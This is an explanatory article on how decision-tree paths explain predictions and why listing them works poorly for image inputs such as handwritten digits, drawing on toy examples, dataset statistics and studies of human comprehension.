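# Explaining a decision tree's prediction by marking the features on its path

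## How a decision tree predicts and how its path is read

A decision tree is a machine-learning model that predicts by running a sequence of simple tests on its input. A bank's tree might compare an applicant's credit score with a fixed number, then compare the applicant's debt-to-income ratio with another, and end at "grant" or "refuse". The tests an applicant went through also explain the outcome. Parr (2023) gives this example in *Visualizing and interpreting decision trees*, where a rejected applicant could look at the tree and find that the credit score was too low or the debt ratio too high. The sequence is much harder to use for images and speech, because it is a list of pixel positions and brightness values (or their acoustic counterparts). Some authors therefore mark the tested pixels on the image instead of printing the list.

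### Features, tests, nodes and leaves

The input to a decision tree is a fixed list of features, which are measured properties such as the width of a petal, the number of a defendant's earlier offenses, or the brightness of the pixel in the top left corner. The tree is a branching diagram of nodes. Each inner node has a test, usually whether one feature is above a threshold, and two branches, one for each result. Some trees test a weighted sum of several features instead. A node with no branches leaving it is a leaf, and it holds a prediction, which is a class in a classification tree or a number, such as a price, in a regression tree.

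To make a prediction, the software starts at the topmost node, the root, applies the test there, follows the matching branch to the next node, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf. The tests along that route and their results make up the input's path. Every node except the root has exactly one incoming branch, so only one path leads to each leaf, and a tree has as many paths as leaves. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) call the path the "direct reason" for a prediction in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*.

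### How software grows a tree

People rarely choose the tests by hand. Software picks them, using training examples whose classes are already known. Parr and Grover, in *How to visualize decision trees*, describe the search as an exhaustive comparison: at the root, the software tries the features and their possible thresholds, each of which divides the examples into two groups, and keeps the split that leaves the groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity of a group,

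$$H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the group. $H$ is 0 when the group contains a single class and 0.5 when it is an even mix of two. The score of a split is the average of $H$ over the two groups, weighted by their sizes, and lower is better. The software then repeats the search inside each group. It stops at a preset depth, or when a group has too few examples left to divide, as scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a manual page for a widely used Python library, sets out.

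This procedure is greedy: it takes the best next split without looking further ahead. Finding the best whole tree is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly in every case. The library scikit-learn still uses an optimized version of CART, an algorithm from 1984. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that CART does not optimize a global objective, and that newer algorithms can find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), however, puts the practical limit for optimal trees at a depth of 4. The two statements are compatible if the sparse trees are also shallow.

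### A tree on four pixels

Audemard and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a small tree that separates Cattleya orchids from other orchids by four yes-or-no features, including whether the flowers are fragrant and whether they are large. PyXAI's *Building Decision Trees*, a tutorial for a software library that computes explanations, builds the same tree in code, node by node. Replacing the four botanical features with pixels turns the tree into a classifier for two-by-two images. Pixel 1 is top left, pixel 2 top right, pixel 3 bottom left and pixel 4 bottom right. Each pixel is either on or off, so there are sixteen possible images. The class is "yes" when pixel 4 is on and either pixel 1 is on or pixels 2 and 3 both are.

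```
pixel 1?
├─ off: pixel 2?
│       ├─ off: NO
│       └─ on:  pixel 3?
│               ├─ off: NO
│               └─ on:  pixel 4?
│                       ├─ off: NO
│                       └─ on:  YES
└─ on:  pixel 2?
        ├─ off: pixel 3?
        │       ├─ off: pixel 4?
        │       │       ├─ off: NO
        │       │       └─ on:  YES
        │       └─ on:  pixel 4?
        │               ├─ off: NO
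        │               └─ on:  YES
        └─ on:  pixel 3?
                ├─ off: pixel 4?
                │       ├─ off: NO
                │       └─ on:  YES
                └─ on:  pixel 4?
                        ├─ off: NO
                        └─ on:  YES
```

The tree has eleven tests and twelve leaves. The image with all four pixels on takes the lower branch at every test, so its path is pixel 1 on, pixel 2 on, pixel 3 on, pixel 4 on, class "yes". The image with all pixels off has a shorter path (pixel 1 off, pixel 2 off, class "no"), and the software never reads its pixels 3 and 4.

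### Reading a path as an explanation

The path through a real tree takes a little more work to record, because features have numerical values and the same feature can come up more than once. The reader follows the input down the tree and writes out each test, preferably with the value that decided it. scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure* does this for a five-node tree that sorts iris flowers into three species. The first test flower has a petal width of 2.4 cm, which is above the root's threshold of 0.80, and a petal length of 5.1 cm, which is above the next threshold of 4.95. Having the values next to the thresholds shows that the width passed its test easily, whereas a petal two millimeters shorter would have sent the flower to a different leaf and species.

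The reader then looks at the leaf, whose class is the prediction. The software also stores the leaf's class shares, the proportions of each class among the training examples that reached it. The iris flower's leaf has 38 training flowers of the species virginica (97.4%) and 1 of versicolor (2.6%). Two leaves can have the same class but very different shares, so an explanation that gives only the class leaves out information the reader would probably want.

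When a path tests the same feature more than once, the explanation should merge those tests into one condition. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, discuss a tree for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, in which some paths test the number of prior offenses twice. The tree predicts "yes" for a 20-year-old with two priors and no juvenile crimes, whose path has four conditions: at most three priors, age 25 or under, no juvenile crimes, and at least two priors. Merging the first and last into "two or three priors" leaves three conditions. In general, a merged condition allows only the values that satisfy every test of that feature on the path. Merging loses the order of the tests, but the order doesn't matter because the input has to satisfy all the conditions.

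Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, gives the procedure in ten lines of pseudocode. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound for every feature, starting at minus and plus infinity. At a test of the form "is feature $j$ at most $v$?", it sets the upper bound of feature $j$ to $v$ if the answer is yes and the lower bound to $v$ if it is no. At a leaf, it returns the prediction and the bounds. The explanation omits any feature whose bounds are both still infinite.

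Overwriting the old bound like this is safe only if each new threshold falls inside the interval already reached. A threshold outside it would create a branch that no input could take. Izza and colleagues assume that trees have no such branches, but note that some recent learning tools produce them.

How much merging shortens a path depends on the features. PyXAI's *Direct Reason* shows a path from a tree of 564 nodes, built from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Merging reduces the path's ten tests to nine conditions, because most features in that dataset are yes-or-no and there is no reason to test them twice. Conditions on these features still need translating. For example, "Age_Above_FourtyFive > 0.5" just means that the defendant is over 45.

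### What the path guarantees

Any input that passes the same tests with the same results gets the same prediction. This follows directly from how the tree works, since such an input lands on the same leaf. With $l_j$ and $u_j$ for the merged bounds on feature $j$, $F$ for the set of features on the path, and $c$ for the class at its leaf, the guarantee reads

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \big(l_j < x_j \le u_j \ \text{ for all } j \in F\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{prediction}(x) = c.$$

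Any input that meets the conditions on the path gets the same prediction, whatever values its other features take, including values that never occurred in the training data. This guarantee is much stronger than anything an estimate of each feature's importance provides.

The guarantee is stronger for some paths than for others, however. In the 2×2 tree, the path of the all-off image leaves two pixels free, so it covers four images. The path of the all-on image fixes all four pixels and covers only that image, so its guarantee is true but merely restates that image's prediction.

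An input can fail a test on the path and still get the same class. For example, an image with pixel 2 off and the other three on fails the second test on the all-on image's path, but its class is still "yes". Someone who reads "pixel 2 is on" in the explanation could easily conclude, wrongly, that switching it off would change the outcome. Finding out what would have to change for a different outcome requires looking at other paths in the tree.

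The guarantee also covers only how the tree reached its prediction, not whether the prediction is correct. The COMPAS tree classified about 66% of its test cases correctly, and its paths are equally exact for the cases it got wrong.

### What the path leaves out

A path does not show why the tree has these tests in this order. The orchid tree was made by hand as an illustration, and greedy software would have built a different one. Suppose the software trains on all sixteen images, five of which have the class "yes". The Gini impurity at the start is 0.43. Splitting on pixel 1 lowers it to 0.36, and splitting on pixel 2 or 3 lowers it only to 0.42. Splitting on pixel 4 lowers it to 0.23, because every image with pixel 4 off is a "no". The software therefore puts pixel 4 at the root, and by the same calculation it tests pixel 1 next. The resulting tree has four tests in all and agrees with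 the larger orchid tree on every image, but its path for the all-on image has two tests (pixel 4 on, pixel 1 on) instead of four. A reader could not have known from the four-test path alone whether every test on it was needed.

With real data, the choice of tests is even less stable. Breiman (2001) reports that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. The person whose loan the bank refused might then get a different reason for the refusal. Suzuki treats this as a practical problem for organizations that retrain their trees as new data come in, since users may lose trust in a model whose explanations change. Suzuki proposes a version of CART that penalizes such changes during training.

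A path can also be fully traceable yet explain little. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a tree that has to separate the points above the line $y = x$ from those below it. Each test can only compare $x$ or $y$ with a fixed number, so the tree approximates the line with a staircase, and each additional step requires more tests. A path through that tree gives a box around the point, but it doesn't contain the simple explanation that $y$ is larger than $x$.

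### Why trees became the standard example of an interpretable model

Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, gave trees a grade that people still quote: "On interpretability, trees rate an A+." Breiman supported the grade with an anecdote. In the late 1970s Breiman studied why criminal cases took so long to come to trial, grew a large tree from Colorado court records, and explained it to the state's assembled judges. One split singled out District N, where delays were longer. Breiman didn't comment on it, but on the way out overheard one judge telling another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge understood the split without needing statistics, but it mattered that the split was about something the judge already had opinions on.

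Later authors have given more systematic reasons for considering decision trees interpretable. Audemard and colleagues point out that each node has its own meaning and that a single path accounts for each input's class. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) adds that a person can interpret parts of a tree separately and trace a decision by hand, provided that the tree has few nodes, little depth and few features. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) audits published tree studies by matching the predictors they report against legally regulated categories of data, which is feasible because such studies often list exactly what their trees test. Izza and colleagues, who criticize trees' reputation for interpretability, attribute it to the expectation that good trees are shallow and should therefore have short paths, which make explanations easier to understand.

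In the same essay, Breiman gave trees only a B for prediction. Rudin objects that the grade applies to CART, not to trees in general, and that for most problems with noisy tabular data, such as predicting recidivism, a small optimized tree does about as well as a complicated model. But Rudin makes an exception for computer vision, where neural networks dominate and the labels have little noise, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Breiman's results on handwritten ZIP code digits, scanned at 16×16 pixels, are consistent with this exception. A single tree misclassified 17.1% of the test images, a random forest (a vote among many trees) 6.2%, and a neural network designed for the task 5.1%.

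## When the list of tests is too long, or one of too many

"Two or three priors, age 25 or under, no juvenile crimes" is a usable explanation. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Rectified Decision Trees*, argue that such a list stops being useful when the input is a picture or a speech recording, because "a single category will have a large number of different decision paths". They accept that the path represents the tree's decision, but instead of listing it, they color the tested pixels on the image.

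A reader could object that a list of tests is too long to follow. A reader could also object that even short lists differ from one handwritten seven to another, so understanding why the tree called one image a seven explains little about the next. Bai and colleagues make only the second objection. Length matters most to someone asking about a single prediction, while the variety of lists matters to someone who wants to know how the tree recognizes sevens in general.

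The 2×2 tree already has this variety. Each of the five "yes" images ends on its own leaf, so the tree has five different four-test lists for one class. The smaller equivalent tree, with pixel 4 at the root, has only two lists for "yes": pixels 4 and 1 on (four images), or pixel 4 on, pixel 1 off, and pixels 2 and 3 on (one image). No tree with single-pixel tests could have only one list for "yes", because the conditions on a path must all hold and the class has an "either ... or" in it. So some of the variety comes from the class, and the rest from the particular tree.

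### How many paths a digit has, and how long they are

Bai and colleagues trained a standard tree on MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The tree has 5,957 nodes and classifies 87.55% of the test images correctly. Adding a test replaces one leaf with two, so a tree with $n$ nodes has $(n+1)/2$ leaves. This tree therefore has 2,979 leaves, or an average of 298 paths for each of the ten digits. If the sevens were spread evenly over 298 leaves, two sevens picked at random would share a path about once in 300 tries. Some leaves probably hold far more images than others, which would make shared paths more common.

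The number of leaves also sets a lower limit on the average length of the paths. A tree with at most $d$ tests on any path has at most $2^d$ leaves, and the average depth of the leaves is smallest when they all lie at nearly the same depth. With $L$ for the number of leaves and $d_i$ for the number of tests on the path to leaf $i$,

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} d_i \ \ge\ \log_2 L .$$

A binary tree with 2,979 leaves must average at least about 11.5 tests per leaf. Software that chooses splits greedily rarely grows a tree balanced enough to reach that minimum, so the real average is probably higher.

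But the average over images can be lower, because many images may end on leaves near the root. The smaller 2×2 tree has five leaves at depths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Their average depth is 2.8, which is above the lower bound of $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$, but the average path over the sixteen images has only 1.9 tests, since half of the images reach a leaf after the first test.

About twelve tests is still a fair guess for a typical path in the digit tree. Twelve tests would use under 2% of the 784 pixels, and the path would not be much longer than the ten-test path through the COMPAS tree. At best, doubling the number of leaves adds only one test to the average path, so even a very large tree can have paths of moderate length. The number of lists in the digit tree is much more unusual than their length.

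### Why some trees have so many paths

Bai and colleagues connect the large number of paths with high-dimensional inputs. If they are right, trees on datasets with many features should have more paths per class than trees on ordinary tabular data. An expanded version of the paper, *Rectified Decision Trees* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020), has the figures to check this. It counts the "rules" of standard trees on ten other datasets, where a rule is the path to one leaf. The table below adds the digit tree, with its calculated number of leaves, and sorts the datasets by size.

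| Dataset | Examples | Features | Classes | Paths | Paths per class | Examples per path | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 (board game) | 67,557 | 42 | 3 | 9,073 | 3,024 | 7.4 | 71.7% |
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 784 | 10 | 2,979 | 298 | 20.1 | 87.6% |
| Adult (census) | 48,842 | 14 | 2 | 3,941 | 1,971 | 12.4 | 81.9% |
| Bank (marketing) | 45,211 | 17 | 2 | 2,153 | 1,077 | 21.0 | 87.6% |
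| Letter (printed letters) | 20,000 | 15 | 26 | 1,383 | 53 | 14.5 | 85.7% |
| EEG (brain signals) | 14,980 | 15 | 2 | 931 | 466 | 16.1 | 82.9% |
| Isolet (spoken letters) | 7,797 | 617 | 26 | 354 | 14 | 22.0 | 79.8% |
| CMC (contraceptive choice) | 1,473 | 9 | 3 | 315 | 105 | 4.7 | 48.3% |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 114 | 57 | 8.8 | 68.4% |
| CRX (credit) | 690 | 15 | 2 | 52 | 26 | 13.3 | 80.5% |
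| Land-cover | 675 | 147 | 9 | 43 | 5 | 15.7 | 76.6% |

Neither the number of features nor the number of classes predicts the number of paths. The tree for Isolet, the speech dataset, has 617 features to choose from but only 354 paths, or 14 per spoken letter. The Adult tree, which predicts from 14 features whether a person has a high income, has 1,971 paths per class, more than six times as many as the digit tree.

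The number of examples is a much better guide. The ten datasets of Li and colleagues have the same order by size as by number of paths, without exception. Only MNIST breaks the order, with more examples than Adult but fewer paths. The number of paths differs by a factor of about 200 between datasets, while the number of examples per path stays between about 5 and 22. (These figures include test examples for every dataset except MNIST, so the training groups on the other leaves are smaller still.)

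This pattern follows from how Li and colleagues grew the trees. The software splits any group that has more than five examples and more than one class, and they did not prune the trees afterwards by cutting off branches that contribute little. As long as the classes remain mixed, more examples mean more groups to split. Growing trees on increasingly large samples from one dataset would test this more cleanly than comparing eleven different datasets, but the stopping rule makes the same result likely.

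The number of examples only partly explains the number of paths. CMC has about one and a half times as many examples as German but almost three times as many paths. CMC records which contraceptive method women chose, and women with similar records often made different choices. No test can separate such overlapping classes properly, so the software keeps splitting until the groups are too small to split further. CMC, German and Connect-4 have the three lowest accuracies in the table and the fewest examples per path.

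But low accuracy can also have a different cause. In Connect-4, the class is the result of perfect play from a given position, so the same position never has two classes. Its tree still has the most paths, because the result depends on how the pieces are placed relative to each other, and a test on one square captures very little of that. Handwritten digits are probably closer to Connect-4 than to CMC, since most have an undisputed label.

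Li and colleagues also trained trees on a stronger model's output probabilities instead of the plain class labels, and the results help distinguish these causes. With a random forest as the stronger model, the Adult tree shrank from 3,941 paths to 1,122, while its accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.2%. Most of its paths had therefore been unnecessary for accuracy, and many had probably fitted noise. The digit tree changed much less. With three neural networks as the stronger model, it had between 5,173 and 5,803 nodes, which is still 259 to 290 paths per digit, and its accuracy rose by about one percentage point at most. The Letter tree also barely shrank. Connect-4 doesn't fit this division, because its tree lost half of its paths even though its labels had no noise.

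Limiting the tree's growth has an even larger effect on the Adult data. In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) limited CART to four tests per path and got trees with 14.4 leaves on average. The trees' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each of the two classes) was 0.785, compared with 0.780 for XGBoost, which combines many trees. Balanced accuracy isn't comparable with the plain accuracy in the table, but the Adult data probably didn't require the thousands of paths in the unpruned tree.

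The premise of the many-paths argument therefore holds for the digit tree, but it holds equally for large unpruned trees on ordinary tables, where people do use lists. Li and colleagues themselves offer two paths from a German credit tree as reasonable explanations, although that tree has dozens of paths per class. One of them predicts bad credit for a customer with a checking account and a long loan. A loan officer can assess those conditions without knowing any other path in the tree, but couldn't assess a condition on a single pixel's brightness that way. Because a class has many paths, one list can't represent the whole class, but that alone doesn't make the list a bad explanation of its own input.

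### How people cope with longer paths

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) ran the most detailed experiment on trees, reported in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They gave 69 respondents, including data-mining experts and students, up to 98 questions about small trees, with 3 to 11 leaves, that sort animals into classes such as mammals and insects. Some questions asked for an animal's class. Others asked which of its features would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which were irrelevant if the tree was to give it a different class.

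The researchers varied the shape of the tree and the depth of the deepest leaf that a respondent needed for the answer. This depth had the strongest effect on speed. When respondents only had to classify an animal, going one step deeper significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16 of 18. It had no effect on accuracy, since respondents answered 97.6% of these questions correctly. Questions about what would have to change were harder. They took 27 seconds on average instead of 18, and respondents answered 87.7% of them correctly, with experts at 96% and students at 83%.

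Respondents also rated how comprehensible whole trees were. The average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. So a tree with many leaves looks difficult as a whole, while a single question takes longer mostly because the leaf it concerns is deeper. However, the longest path in the survey had seven tests, and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying the results to much larger trees.

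Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 participants to work out a model's output by hand, and then to say what it would be for a slightly different input. They measured the effort by counting the operations a computer needs for the same prediction. A path with 5 tests takes 17 operations and a path with 10 takes 32, which is three per test plus two, so a path with 12 tests through the digit tree would take 38. As the number of operations increased, participants took longer and made more mistakes. But the comparison included logistic regression and neural networks, where participants had to multiply and add, so it doesn't show how much longer tree paths alone would reduce accuracy.

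In a related experiment, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people and showed them sets of if-then rules about the food or medicine of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one part of the study, the sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each additional line added about one second to the answer time but had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and counted only those who passed the practice questions, which left 128 of the 300 recruits in this part. Both choices probably kept the number of mistakes down. Asking whether a changed input would change the answer had a much larger effect than adding lines. People took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer that question than to work out the output in the first place, and they made more mistakes.

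No participant in these experiments read a twelve-test path about pixels, so any conclusion about such paths is an extrapolation. People could probably follow one correctly if they took their time. They would likely have more trouble saying what would change the prediction, because this was already harder with short paths and familiar features.

The form of the explanation matters too. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) compared decision tables, trees and two kinds of rules. Users of the tables were more accurate, faster and more confident. The participants were business students with no experience of any of these formats, according to Piltaver and colleagues. In Piltaver and colleagues' own survey, people found a drawn tree easier to understand than the same tree as indented text, with an average rating of 2.31 on a scale where 3 means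 "much more comprehensible". Meaningful feature names also helped, with a rating of 1.54 over arbitrary ones. A printed list of pixel positions has neither a drawing nor meaningful names.

Even a very small tree can put people off. *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, showed participants a tree with two features and two layers, and some thought it shouldn't be on the first screen. One compared it to a running program. Another, looking at a house price prediction, only wanted to see where that house was on its branch. This participant wanted the path without the rest of the tree, which suggests that someone who cares about one case may not mind the hundreds of other paths for the same class.

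Shorter explanations aren't necessarily more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) collected about 3,000 judgments from online workers on the plausibility of different rules and found no strong preference for simple ones. The paper argues that, other things being equal, a longer explanation may persuade people more. This doesn't contradict the results on answer times, because it concerns whether people accept an explanation, not whether they can use it.

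### Measuring the size of an explanation

The simplest measure of an explanation's size is the number of tests on the path. Park and colleagues mention an alternative by Souza and colleagues, who count the distinct features on the path. A feature that the path tests twice counts once, so the four-test path for the 20-year-old defendant has size three. For an image, this count is the number of pixels that path marking would color.

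It is less certain whether repeated tests make a path harder to read. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* argues that they obscure the relationship between the feature and the outcome. Lage and colleagues varied how often the same condition appeared in a set of rules, from two to five times, and found no significant effect on answer time. However, their conditions were repeated across different rules rather than along one path, and didn't narrow a numerical range in several steps.

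*Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) starts from a customer who asks why a model made a particular decision. It deals mainly with decision lists, in which the software goes through if-then rules in order and applies the first one that fits. If rule $j$ decides the case and $|\pi_i|$ is the number of conditions in rule $i$, the size of the explanation is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{j} |\pi_i| + 1 ,$$

because the customer also needs to know why none of the earlier rules applied. A short rule near the end of the list can therefore have a very long explanation. For a tree, the paper takes the path as the explanation.

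All of these measures concern one prediction, so they don't capture the variety of paths in the tree. The number of leaves reflects that variety but not the length of each path. Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure that combines the two by adding up the number of branches at every node along each path, then summing the results for all paths. Its correlation with their respondents' ratings was 0.90, or 0.94 when each leaf was weighted by the proportion of examples that reach it. The number of leaves alone did slightly better, at least on their small trees.

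### Limiting the depth

Researchers often limit the size of explanations by setting a maximum tree depth before training. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* calls depths of two to six reasonable, following Souza and colleagues. Standard CART trees averaged 82.3% accuracy across the paper's datasets at depth four and 85.1% at depth six. Park and colleagues set the limit at four, for cases where someone has to check individual predictions by hand.

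Some authors justify such limits with research on memory. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a limit of five to nine items for human understanding. It compared CART trees with maximum depths of 4 and 20, and the deeper trees had lower accuracy and explanations well above this limit. The comparison came from an early stage of the work, without pruning or a fixed minimum number of examples per leaf, which put the deeper trees at a disadvantage. The limit is also less strict than it looks. Lage and colleagues point out that an item in memory can be a group of things recognized as a unit, just as "CIAFBINSA" is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Twelve conditions might therefore be manageable if some of them obviously belonged together, but pixel positions in a list have no such obvious grouping.

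In a tree with two branches per test, limiting the depth also limits the number of different paths. A depth of six allows at most 64 leaves, or about six per digit instead of 298. The limit is looser when a test can have more than two branches. Park and colleagues developed a tree whose tests divide a feature into up to four ranges, and compared it with CART on 21 datasets at a maximum depth of four. Its average path was shorter (2.95 tests instead of 3.42) and its balanced accuracy slightly higher (0.832 instead of 0.822), but it had twice as many leaves (20.6 instead of 10.3). On a dataset of telescope signals, it had 77 leaves to CART's 15, though its paths were still shorter. This tree would be better for explaining a single prediction, but a user trying to understand the whole class might prefer CART's.

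These comparisons used tabular data, so they don't show how much a limit of four or six tests would reduce accuracy on images. The reduction could be considerable, because a path with six tests uses at most six of an image's 784 pixels.

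## Why a test on one pixel or one sound feature says little

A loan officer can assess a condition such as "no checking account" by itself, but a person can learn little about a handwritten digit from "pixel 406 is below 0.5". If the pixels of a 28×28 image are numbered from 0 to 783, row by row, pixel 406 is in the fifteenth row and fifteenth column, next to the center. With 0 as blank paper and 1 as full ink, the condition means that this spot has little or no ink. That is true of most zeros, which are empty in the middle, but also of a seven whose slanted stroke passes slightly to one side. To tell them apart, a person has to look at the surrounding pixels, which the test doesn't include.

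### A condition that means something alone

The checking account comes from the German credit tree. Besides the path for bad credit, Bai and colleagues show one that predicts good credit for a customer with no checking account, no other installment plans and no very large loan. They reason that someone with so little debt should be a safe customer.

The label "no checking account" is probably wrong, although the explanation sounds plausible. The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen*, a German code table for the original data, gives the share of good and bad credits for every answer. Customers without a checking account make up 19.86% of the 700 good credits and 45.00% of the 300 bad ones, so about 49% of these customers failed to repay as agreed. Among customers with at least 200 marks in the account, or a salary account for at least a year, only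 about 12% failed.

In the German table, these safest customers have code 4. WU Vienna's copy of the codebook for the widely used Statlog version defines the fourth code as "no checking account". According to *South German Credit* (2019), the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected edition of the data, the Statlog version has "severe errors in the coding information". Bai and colleagues most likely used the Statlog version, since they cite the repository as of 2017. If so, their path describes customers with a healthy account rather than no account.

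An explanation can therefore be wrong even when each of its tests is meaningful by itself, and people can still find good reasons for it. But someone who knows banking could find it odd that having no account is a good sign, and go back to the data. Nobody has comparable expectations about pixel 406, so a reader couldn't notice if a programming error swapped two pixel numbers in a printed path.

### When the digit moves by one pixel

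The meaning of a pixel test also depends on where the digit sits in the frame. We can show this with the 2×2 tree by adding a blank column to the right of the image. The column gives the drawing room to move, and the tree never tests it. The drawing is a diagonal stroke from pixel 1 to pixel 4, one of the five "yes" images.

```
before      after moving right
# . .       . # .
. # .       . . #
```

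Pixels 1 and 2 are still the first two positions in the top row, and pixels 3 and 4 the first two in the bottom row. Before the move, the path is pixel 1 on, pixel 2 off, pixel 3 off, pixel 4 on, which leads to class "yes". After the move, it is pixel 1 off, pixel 2 on, pixel 3 off, which leads to class "no". A person would say the stroke is the same. The smaller equivalent tree reaches the same wrong answer even sooner, because its first test is on pixel 4, which is now blank.

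Real pen strokes are usually wider than one pixel, so some tests give the same result after a small shift. When a vertical stroke of width $w$ moves one pixel to the right, the column at its left edge becomes blank and a new column on the right fills with ink, but the $w-1$ columns in between don't change. Only tests near an edge can change, while those in the middle of a thick stroke or on background far from it keep their results.

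A long path, however, has many chances for at least one test to change. If each of $d$ tests changes its result with probability $q$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{same leaf}) = (1-q)^d .$$

If each of twelve tests had a 10% chance of changing its result, the image would reach its old leaf only 28% of the time. This illustrates how quickly small risks add up along a path. It doesn't estimate lost accuracy, because real tests aren't independent and the new leaf might have the same class.

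The standard accuracy figures for MNIST mostly don't reflect this problem, because the digits are centered in their frames. The figures therefore measure how well a tree classifies centered digits. To measure how much a shift lowers accuracy, one would train a tree on these digits and test it on shifted copies.

*Forward Thinking* (2017) instead deals with movement through its training data. It describes a forest with several layers of 2,000 trees, trained on the original images plus four copies of each, made by "single-pixel wiggling". The forest classified 97.58% of the standard test digits correctly. Those digits were in their usual places, so this figure doesn't measure how much accuracy a tree trained without the extra copies would lose on moved ones. The extra copies also wouldn't make individual tests easier to read. Each test would still refer to a fixed position, so a single tree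 would need different tests for different placements of the same stroke, and probably more leaves.

### Tests that succeed because a pixel is blank

Two of the four tests on the diagonal stroke's original path have the result "off". This result is common with handwritten digits because most of the image is background. Someone who expects the path to trace the strokes of a seven will therefore find tests on pixels where the seven has no ink.

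An empty area of a picture can be good evidence. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, give several examples from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Their trees test features computed by a neural network, not raw pixels, and the researchers could map which areas of the picture influence each test. One test separates shoes from bags mainly by the upper left area, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap above the toes. Another uses the space between the legs to separate trousers from T-shirts.

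The researchers also tried this on an oddly shaped bag that both the network and the tree had classified as a shoe. After they drew in the missing corner, both classified it as a bag.

"There is a gap between the legs" is an easy reason to understand, but it describes a whole area and where that area sits on the garment. A single blank pixel there is much weaker evidence, because it could be blank due to the gap, a small garment, or a garment that sits further to one side. "No checking account" also describes something missing, but if the feature is labeled correctly, it has only one meaning.

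### Low accuracy as a symptom

If a single pixel carries so little information, a tree that tests pixels one at a time should be less accurate than a model that can combine them. In the 2019 experiments by Bai and colleagues, the tree reached 87.55% on MNIST, while the three neural networks that served as its teachers reached 98.33% to 99.49%. Training the tree on the networks' output probabilities hardly narrowed this gap. Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to the tree's inability to learn spatial relationships between raw pixels, though in the expanded version of their paper they write only that this "may be" the reason.

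Results for other models suggest the caution was justified. Zhou and Feng trained several such models for *Deep Forest* (2017), including a random forest of 2,000 trees and a support vector machine, which classifies an image by its overall similarity to selected training images.

| Model | Correct on MNIST | Errors | Built-in use of neighboring pixels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 87.55% | 12.45% | no | Bai and colleagues |
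| Random forest | 96.80% | 3.20% | no | *Deep Forest* |
| Multilayer perceptron | 98.33% | 1.67% | no | Bai and colleagues |
| Support vector machine | 98.60% | 1.40% | no | *Deep Forest* |
| LeNet-5 | 99.42% | 0.58% | yes | Bai and colleagues |
| VGG-11 | 99.49% | 0.51% | yes | Bai and colleagues |

LeNet-5 and VGG-11 are convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches. A multilayer perceptron, like the tree, receives the pixels as a plain list. If someone scrambled the pixels of all the images in the same way, the perceptron and the tree should do about as well as before, while the convolutional networks would lose their advantage. Yet the perceptron closes 10.8 percentage points of the 11.9-point gap between the tree and VGG-11, so most of the gap can't come from the tree's lack of built-in information about which pixels are neighbors.

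Another advantage of the perceptron is that it can form weighted sums of all 784 pixels and so learn relationships between them from the data, including spatial ones. A path in the tree combines perhaps a dozen pixels and applies only a yes-or-no test to each. In this wider sense, Bai and colleagues could still be right that the tree has trouble with relationships between pixels.

Another cause seems to be that single-pixel tests contain much more information than one path can use. Each tree in the random forest also tests one pixel at a time, but together the trees make only about a quarter as many errors as the single tree. A path can't keep testing more pixels, because each split divides the training images between two branches. Splitting 60,000 images in half twelve times leaves only about 15 in each group.

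Information about neighborhoods seems to matter more for the last few errors. Zhou and Feng's layered forest, gcForest, has a scanning step in which small windows slide over the image. *Forward Thinking* quotes an accuracy of 97.85% for gcForest without this step, while *Deep Forest* reports 99.26% with the default settings, which include it. The two figures come from different experiments, but accuracy is higher with scanning, as expected.

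Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, are harsher than Bai and colleagues. They call single-feature trees "wholly inadequate" for complex inputs such as the pixels of an image, and say they are easy to interpret only when fairly small. They use this claim to motivate a different kind of tree, but don't test the claim on raw pixels.

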